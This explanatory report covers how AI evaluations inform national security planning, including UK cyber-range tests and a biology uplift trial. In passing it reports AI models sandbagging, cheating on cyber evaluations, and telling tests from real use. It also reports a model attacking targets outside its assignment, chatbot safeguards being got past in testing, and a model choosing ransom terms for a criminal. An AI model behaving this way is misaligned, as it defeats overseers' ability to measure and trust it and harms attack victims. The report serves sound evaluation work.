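# AI model evaluations in national security planning and AGI governance scenarios

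## What evaluations measure and what security planners need to know

An AI model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Companies run such tests to compare their models and to decide when and how to release them. Governments run them because a model that writes software or answers questions in biology may also help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon, and officials would like to know how much help it gives before an adversary finds out. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By May 2026 the US evaluation centre, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that had not yet reached the public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST,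 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the centre's parent body, and CAISI was the centre's name at the time.)

Officials and researchers also use the results to think ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. In both cases, planners need to know about people, places and consequences, but the tests measure only the model.

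### Kinds of evaluation

The simplest evaluation is a list of questions. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of doctoral-level science questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped prepare, notes that leading models now outscore people with doctorates on it. Question benchmarks are cheap to run, but their scores are easy to misread. If the questions were in a model's training data, its score partly measures memory, and most developers do not disclose whether they were. Models can also use shortcuts to reach the right answers on multiple-choice tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions change results, predicts that such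 tests will misstate the risk from models' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, though it extrapolates from tests on other subjects.

Agent tasks come closer to real work. An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, and the tester gives it a goal inside a simulated environment. CyberGym, a test listed in the catalogue that accompanies *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), assesses whether agents can exploit more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities from major software projects. Agent tasks are also used to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

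A human uplift trial measures how much a model changes people's performance on a task. Some participants use the model, others use the resources they would otherwise have, such as the internet, and the difference in performance is the uplift. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, software developers believed that AI was making them more productive, but it had slowed experienced programmers by 19 percent on complex tasks. The tools in that study date from 2025 at the latest, and newer ones might reverse the finding. A benchmark score for the model alone could not show whether the tools speed programmers up or slow them down.

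Questions, agent tasks and uplift trials all measure capability, which is what a model can do when pushed to its best. Propensity, which is what a model tends to do unprompted, needs a separate test. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gave models a series of foreign-policy scenarios and compared how readily they recommended escalation. In one comparison, a Llama model from Meta leaned further towards escalation than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both gave more escalatory advice to France and the United Kingdom than to the other countries. Both models are now old, but the finding still illustrates what a capability score does not measure. A model may understand a crisis well and still lean towards force, or lean differently depending on whom it advises.

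### Elicitation

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the tester's effort to bring out the model's full capability through prompts, tools, computing power and the removal of safeguards. Bengio and colleagues recount that earlier models improved abruptly at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Many tasks beyond a model at low reasoning effort also come within its reach when it has enough computing power to think the problem through, as Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders. A score therefore reflects the test set-up and computing power as well as the model, and an adversary with more computing power may get more out of the same model.

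Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in a test is evidence of how the safeguard works but very little evidence of what the model knows. For this reason, according to NIST, developers frequently give the US centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Planners care about what the model knows because safeguards fail. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement from an international conference, mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions in reply to requests in Morse code, a flaw that researchers found only after the system's release. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and nobody can then withdraw their access.

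Tests with the safeguards left on instead measure how hard it would be for a user of the commercial product to get past them. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested four widely used chatbots. They met some resistance from all four but got past it in less than 12 hours on each, according to the trade publication MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

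Evaluations can miss dangerous capabilities even when testers try hard to elicit them. A model that fails a dangerous task might succeed for a more skilful tester, and in experiments some models have performed below their ability during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, so two governments with different scores for the same model may be unable to compare their methods.

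### The decisions that results might inform

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), testimony on behalf of the research institute RAND, Jim Mitre asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the best human programmers. Several officials would have to act on such news, and they would want different things from the evaluators.

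Intelligence analysts would revise their threat assessment to show what states, criminals or terrorists were newly able to do. Those responsible for defence would ask where to spend money, for instance on repairing old software or on tighter control of the materials needed for a biological attack. Somebody would have to decide who gets the model before its general release, and on what terms. OpenAI ties its safeguards to thresholds, which are levels of measured capability at which a stated classification or precaution applies. A capability counts as "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and as "Critical" if it presents a meaningful risk of an unprecedented route. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that an internal advisory group approves the threat models behind these thresholds and that no third party validates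 them.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies that want to use the model themselves need to know whether it is reliable at their own tasks, but CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* finds proper benchmarking studies "few and far between for national security". Other officials want to judge a rival's progress. The US government's AI Action Plan tells the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to regularly assess how far adversaries and allies have adopted AI, and CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* recommends adding model tests to those assessments. But a country can have excellent models and adopt them badly, a position that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared for a military to being a guest at a feast with a jaw wired shut.

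Contingency planning means preparing responses to events that may never happen. Mitre gave the examples of a loss of control over an AI system and a technological surprise that puts China ahead.

An analyst assessing threats would rather overestimate a hostile model than miss what it can do, while a commander choosing software for a headquarters would rather underestimate the software than trust it too much. The same margin of error can therefore be tolerable for one and dangerous for the other. In his talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, RAND fellow Kevin Wei advises evaluators to begin with the capabilities that would prompt a policymaker to act. He also complains that many evaluations "just spit out a number", with no context for the people who must use it.

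### From a score to a decision

Several inferences lie between a test result and any of these decisions, and each makes its own demand for evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that it needs |
|---|---|
| The model got this score on this test | A record of the run, with the prompts, tools, computing budget and scoring rule |
| It has the general capability that the test samples | Results on fresh tasks in other formats; a check of the logs for shortcuts and broken tools |
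| It has that capability in real conditions | Field trials with active defenders, incomplete information and long tasks |
| A particular actor will use it | Intelligence on the actor's access, skill, money and intentions; uplift trials with comparable people |
| The use will cause serious harm | Knowledge of the other steps in an attack, of existing defences and of past incidents |
| A given response is worthwhile | The cost, legality and likely effect of the alternatives |

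A test score by itself shows only how a model performed under the test's conditions. The tester chooses the goal, the tools, the opposition (often none) and what counts as success, all of which vary outside the test. Bengio and colleagues call the failure of test performance to predict real-world usefulness or risk the "evaluation gap". They cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

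*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is an unusually explicit attempt to estimate harm from benchmark scores. It starts with a model of the risk from cyberattacks without AI, which it divides into factors such as the creation of malicious software. For each factor, it selects the most relevant benchmark and maps levels of performance on that benchmark to values of the factor. It assumes that the attacker has complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. The initial results, however, use only two benchmarks to estimate all the factors. One of them, BountyBench, tests whether an AI model can detect, exploit or patch 40 real vulnerabilities. Skill at finding flaws in code is a poor guide to skill at social engineering, which means tricking people into granting access. The researchers had no benchmark for social engineering, and they acknowledge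 this limitation.

The GAO tests are an example of crossing several steps at once. GAO concluded that its investigators "could have caused grave harm to the security and economy of the country" if they had been malicious and carried out the plans, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Outside experts supported the claim that the plans were viable, but the investigators had also drawn on other sources and their own experience, so the tests do not isolate what the chatbots added. MeriTalk reports that GAO accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and said that an actual attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information.

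An evaluation score can overstate or understate what a model can do. Suppose two models, A and B, each try to break into a simulated company network. Model A succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts and model B in 10 percent. Evaluators then learn from the logs that A found the answers on the test machine, while B kept failing because the test software lacked a tool it needed. An attacker might get little help from A against a real target, but a good deal from B after an hour's work on the tools. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes both faults, along with rigid scoring rules and unwarranted refusals that lower scores.

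### AGI, scenarios, forecasts and indicators

Planning for more capable systems is also difficult because people disagree about what they are planning for. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all kinds of mental work. OpenAI writes of systems "generally smarter than humans", while its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AGI is "not a super useful term". The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports three more versions from speakers at a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol: a supply of general cognitive labour limited only by computing power, "deception machines" that leave governments in a lasting fog of war, and a system that greatly speeds up AI research itself. A system could meet one of these definitions but not another. Participants at the meeting preferred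 to specify capabilities, such as automating research or working alone over long periods, and judged many existing benchmarks poorly suited to measuring progress towards them.

Because the term is so loose and the dates are so uncertain, planners use scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of a possible future, used to test plans, and it doesn't need a probability. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. A forecast, by contrast, gives a probability, a date or a quantity. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are generalists skilled at prediction.

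An indicator is an observable result that makes one scenario more likely than another. The same study contains one, which is whether AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Assuming that they do raised the estimate from 8 percent to 18 percent, so a good test of that ability would help distinguish the accelerating scenario from the others. A government could also turn the indicator into a trigger by setting in advance a value at which a named body must act.

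Some scenarios depend on developments that tests of present models cannot measure. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deploys, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life. Pruet and colleagues work for a company that sells AI, and they offer the example as an illustration, without a probability. It still poses a planning problem, because the navy has to commit to the submarines long before anyone can observe whether AI has that effect.

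### Two attitudes to measurement

Those who want governments to rely more on testing argue that the alternative is largely to take developers at their word. Companies keep to themselves much of what they know about problems during development and results on internal tests, and they have in-house systems that are more capable than those they sell. "Independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI", said Chris Fall, then director of the US centre, in the NIST announcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". On this view, an imperfect test by a public body is still worth more than a company's assurance. The argument depends on the public body being in good order, and the US centre now has no permanent head and has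 stopped publishing its research, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Independent en Español.

Sceptics reply that an immature test can do harm if it leads officials to relax. Bengio and colleagues observe that engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and that computer scientists cannot yet offer such robust, quantified assurances for AI. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) applies risk analysis like that used routinely in information security to benchmarks, and lists conditions in which a user might misread a result and draw a harmful conclusion about what a model is fit for.

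Advocates and sceptics of testing differ most over negative results. A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has shown that it can do at least that much. When a model fails, an advocate may take some reassurance, while a sceptic concludes only that one attempt at elicitation did not work. The evidence favours the sceptic here, because present methods cannot establish that a dangerous ability is absent. But RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans whether they expect much of AI or little, so even those who doubt the tests need some way to measure how AI is changing.

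## UK tests of AI network attacks, 2025 to 2026

Since 2023, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, has measured how well AI models can attack computer systems. It has had to make its tests harder several times. It began by questioning chatbots and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed such challenges 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

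Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but an intruder in a company's network may have to link dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025) also wrote in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the challenges represent defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore turned to cyber ranges, which are controlled simulations of real networks. AISI gives an AI agent a goal on the range, such as finding protected data, and the agent works towards it alone.

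### How The Last Ones works

The range called The Last Ones imitates a company's network. It has four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The agent starts with access to the network and has to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI designed a 32-step route to the data and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

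The agent surveys the network, exploits weak points, steals login details, moves from machine to machine and reverse-engineers software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps fall into nine milestones, so testers can score an incomplete attempt. The agent has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. It issues a command, reads the result and decides what to try next. When the record of its work grows too long, the software around it condenses the record.

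In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 and never finished. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower centres on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The earlier checkpoint had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

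### What ten attempts can show

One successful run is enough to show a planner that a model can carry out such an attack on a network like this one, provided that the model did not cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so anyone relying on the successful runs would want to see their logs.

Ten attempts are much less informative about how often a model succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts do not affect one another, 3 successes in 10 give an exact 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent for that chance. At a true rate of 7 percent, only about one in 40 sets of ten attempts would include three or more successes, and three or fewer would be just as rare at a true rate of 65 percent.

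| Model | Range | Finished runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The intervals for the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones overlap widely. If both had a true success rate of 45 percent, the average of the two results, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. The finished runs therefore do not establish that the newer checkpoint is better than the older one or GPT-5.5. The result on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, better supports AISI's claim that a later version of the same model can "meaningfully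 change" its estimates. Even the gap between Mythos Preview's 3 successes in April and Opus 4.6's none could be luck. The average number of steps completed, 22 against 16, is better evidence of a difference between those two models because it includes progress in the failed runs.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. If an attacker makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19 percent at the bottom of the interval for 3 in 10 and 96 percent at the top. That range is of little use for estimating how many break-ins to expect. With ten attempts, however, the chance is about even at the bottom of the interval, and AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at only about $85. A planner worried about a patient attacker can therefore act on even the low figure. Real attempts would not be independent, because a failed one might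 alert the victim.

The intervals also account only for random variation between attempts. All ten attempts took place on the same network, The Last Ones. A thousand more would measure the success rate there quite precisely, but planners would still be unsure how often attacks would succeed on another company's network.

### How fast the models improved

AISI estimates the pace of progress from a separate set of self-contained tasks, since two ranges are too few to show a trend. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need, having timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relying on estimates for the rest. It uses a model's successes and failures to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task the model is expected to complete 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per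 task, which understates what the newest models can do but keeps them comparable with older ones.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, publicised that figure in December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI's estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a two-year planning period, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one. AISI cautions that the fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

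Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and its data support that caution. Only six tasks in the set take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. When a model almost never fails, evaluators cannot tell how long tasks must be before it becomes less reliable, so the upper end of the estimate is very uncertain. AISI also has few human timings for those six tasks.

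The 4.7-month figure is more robust, since leaving out any single model gives a result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from the software tasks of METR, a research non-profit, though METR's measure has its own limits. Both of AISI's estimates still depend on the token limit. Without it, the recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

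### A harder network

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the UK on cyber defence, helped review the design. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has a dedicated workstation for administrators, its systems sign or encrypt internal traffic, and software on its machines looks for malicious activity.

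The designers did not plant a route to the goal, a protected form of an administrator's password. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

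AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The exact confidence intervals for the two successful models begin at 74 and 72 percent, so the test supports the claim that each can solve this network at least most of the time under these conditions. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

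On Zero Energy, AISI observed the Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. This makes it much harder to argue, as a sceptic could about The Last Ones, that the models merely followed a path laid out for them. The ability also extends to real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes previously unknown flaws that the model found in widely used products, including a database system.

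A misconfigured router in AISI's simulated network let the models reach internal services straight away, though without login details. AISI had intended them to break into the machines on the network's edge first. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and the tests ran in November, so a well-run company might already have fixed some of the weaknesses that the models used. AISI plans to correct the router and to test starting points both outside and inside the network.

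### From a range to a real attack

The most important thing missing from both ranges was a security team. On The Last Ones, an agent could set off any number of alarms without penalty. Zero Energy had automatic protection, but nobody to investigate an alert, shut down a machine or change a password. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought that such attacks would be detectable, though detection helps only if the defenders react in time. A median run of 15 hours would give a team on duty around the clock a fair chance to do so, but might give very little chance to a company that doesn't check its alerts over the weekend. AISI has not yet tested whether defenders can stop these attacks in time, and the answer probably matters more to a real victim than the success rates.

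A real attacker also has to break into the network. In 88 percent of incidents at large organisations, attackers began by exploiting a public-facing application or a remote service, sending deceptive messages, or misusing a valid account, according to figures from the NCSC's annual review in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The Last Ones begins after that stage, and the router fault let the models skip much of that stage on Zero Energy. An extortionist must then decide what to steal and how much to demand. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, a criminal used its Claude model for data theft and extortion, and the model chose which data to take and set the ransom, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

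The attacker would also need a model that would comply. AISI ran Zero Energy with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled, while users of the public versions face refusals and monitoring. Those obstacles would disappear once an open-weight model had the same ability.

In other respects a real network may be easier to attack than the simulated one, because real networks have forgotten servers, old software and staff who reuse passwords, none of which AISI simulated. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. According to Help Net Security, he also called it possible, or even "perhaps likely", that the latest models would compromise some of those networks without human help.

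In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and gave support in 337 cases. None of the AI use it observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a summary of the review by the technology trade association techUK. Most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses. These findings are good evidence about the models that criminals were using at the time, but they don't cover GPT-6 Astra, which was released just after the period ended.

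The range scores also do not measure what a model would attack unprompted, because AISI tells the agents to attack. AISI tests this separately. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

### What the British authorities did with the results

AISI says it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and works with bodies such as the NCSC that advise businesses. In April 2026, soon after the Mythos tests, the government published an open letter advising business leaders to take the same precautions against AI-driven attacks as against any others, including the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. In May, the Financial Conduct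 Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury advised financial firms to consider automated defences that could match the speed of AI-driven attacks. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint call to action, that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

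AISI later said that the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had prompted international warnings. That may be right, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the dates alone do not show how much AISI's tests, rather than the announcement, contributed to the warnings. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) has a clearer link to AISI's evaluations, which it cites. It also cautions that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding, and describes work to apply frontier models to the government's own cyber defence.

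The clearest link between these tests and security planning is the advice Haigh published with the Zero Energy results in December 2026. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, patch vulnerabilities within hours, monitor their systems continuously, and replace or disconnect internet-facing equipment that they cannot patch or monitor. He also expected open-weight models to reach a comparable ability during 2027, based on AISI reporting that they trail the frontier by four to six months. That date is less certain than the rest of his advice, because when AISI published a gap of four to seven months in July, it warned that the figure could not be used to predict whether open models would reproduce the large gains of the spring.

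Haigh acknowledged that none of the precautions was new. In its 2025 assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC had already warned that attackers were exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days and that AI would almost certainly shorten that time. The range results gave the NCSC a reason to press for the same measures sooner. They are strong enough to support this because patching quickly and protecting administrators' accounts are worthwhile whether a model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts or 90 percent. Deciding how many incident responders the country needs would require knowing how often attacks on defended networks succeed, which AISI has not measured.

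No public evidence shows that a range result led to a British law, a budget or a restriction on a model. In the United States, by contrast, an executive order followed the release of Mythos. The NCSC's review in November 2026 covered a bill to widen cyber regulation and a five-year programme of automated national defence, but techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* does not connect either to AISI's tests. A year earlier, DSIT had described AISI's first trends report as "not intended to make policy recommendations".

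## Biological and chemical risk: a laboratory trial against benchmark scores

A cyber range can show what an AI agent does alone, because the whole attack takes place on computers. Making a biological or chemical weapon also takes physical work, so officials need to know how much a model helps the person doing it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But in a laboratory trial that summer, novices who could use o3 and other leading models completed a demanding series of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

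### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, the largest public randomised trial of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use search engines, videos and other online resources, but no language models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

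Participants worked without guidance in an equipped laboratory, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
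|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (P = 0.759) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no real difference. The last row is weaker evidence than its P value suggests, because it leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the two groups may have lost different sorts of people.

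The models seem to have helped people get started. Model users had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. They had more trouble when the models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, because the models often got these wrong and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so some of what they lacked was probably easier to learn by watching than by reading.

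After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimate that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95 percent probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74, a fall of about a quarter, and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval), and an 85.5 percent probability that the models improve the success rate at all. These estimates depend on the tasks having enough in common for results on one to be informative about the others.

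### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished the core tasks, and each one raised their group's completion rate by about 1.3 percentage points. With two more successes, the model users would have had a higher rate than the other group, 7.8 percent compared with 6.6 percent.

If the models had doubled the completion rate and the trial had gone exactly as expected, there would have been ten completions among the model users and five in the internet group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the models' favour about one time in seven, well short of the usual standard of one in twenty. With five completions in the internet group, the model users would have needed 13 to meet that standard.

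Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 percent power, assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model users would finish. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. They calculate that, at the internet group's observed completion rate, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. A rough calculation suggests that, with so few people finishing, a trial would need about 450 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

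The result still helps rule out very large effects. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62 (the pooled estimate has the same upper bound by coincidence). If the model users had finished at five times the internet group's rate, about 25 would have done so, but only four did. A fivefold effect matters because the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated an uplift of that size in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's estimates.

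All of this applies to the models of summer 2025. GPT-5 became available to the participants partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. By the time the researchers published six months later, developers had released newer models. These may make fewer of the errors that held people back, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND analysis, finds that many biology benchmark tasks no longer reveal much about new models, but that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. Current models therefore probably help novices more than those of 2025 did, but nobody can calculate how much more from the benchmark scores.

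Some of the obstacles may not depend on the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The review suggests that models may help much more with such tasks than with laboratory work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

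The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, separated the work into tasks and simplified some of them. But they limited the work to eight weeks, and an attacker could take longer.

### How developers classify their models

Developers have to decide on safeguards for a new model before anyone can run a trial on it. Anthropic and OpenAI both tie their safeguards to thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two for chemical and biological weapons. The definitions of both are public, whereas the US government's threshold for cyber capability is classified.

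A model reaches the first level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A well-funded team could then use the model instead of hiring one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

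Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states in its summary that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed assessment, Anthropic is less definite. It calls the question hard to answer with full confidence and explains that it had "conservatively treated" earlier, weaker models as having reached the level. The automated evidence is mostly from virology. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on a test of virology knowledge on which experts averaged 0.22. On another test, the model scored below even the lower level of concern, but Anthropic plans to retire that test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work. The evidence Anthropic lists for the model includes no laboratory trial with novices.

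Its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 depends more on the judgement of experts who worked with the model. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to that of a world-leading expert, the biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Reviewers found that it offered few new ideas, produced overconfident plans and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Three chemists are too few to show whether the score of 0 was accurate or resulted from bad luck or unusually strict scoring.

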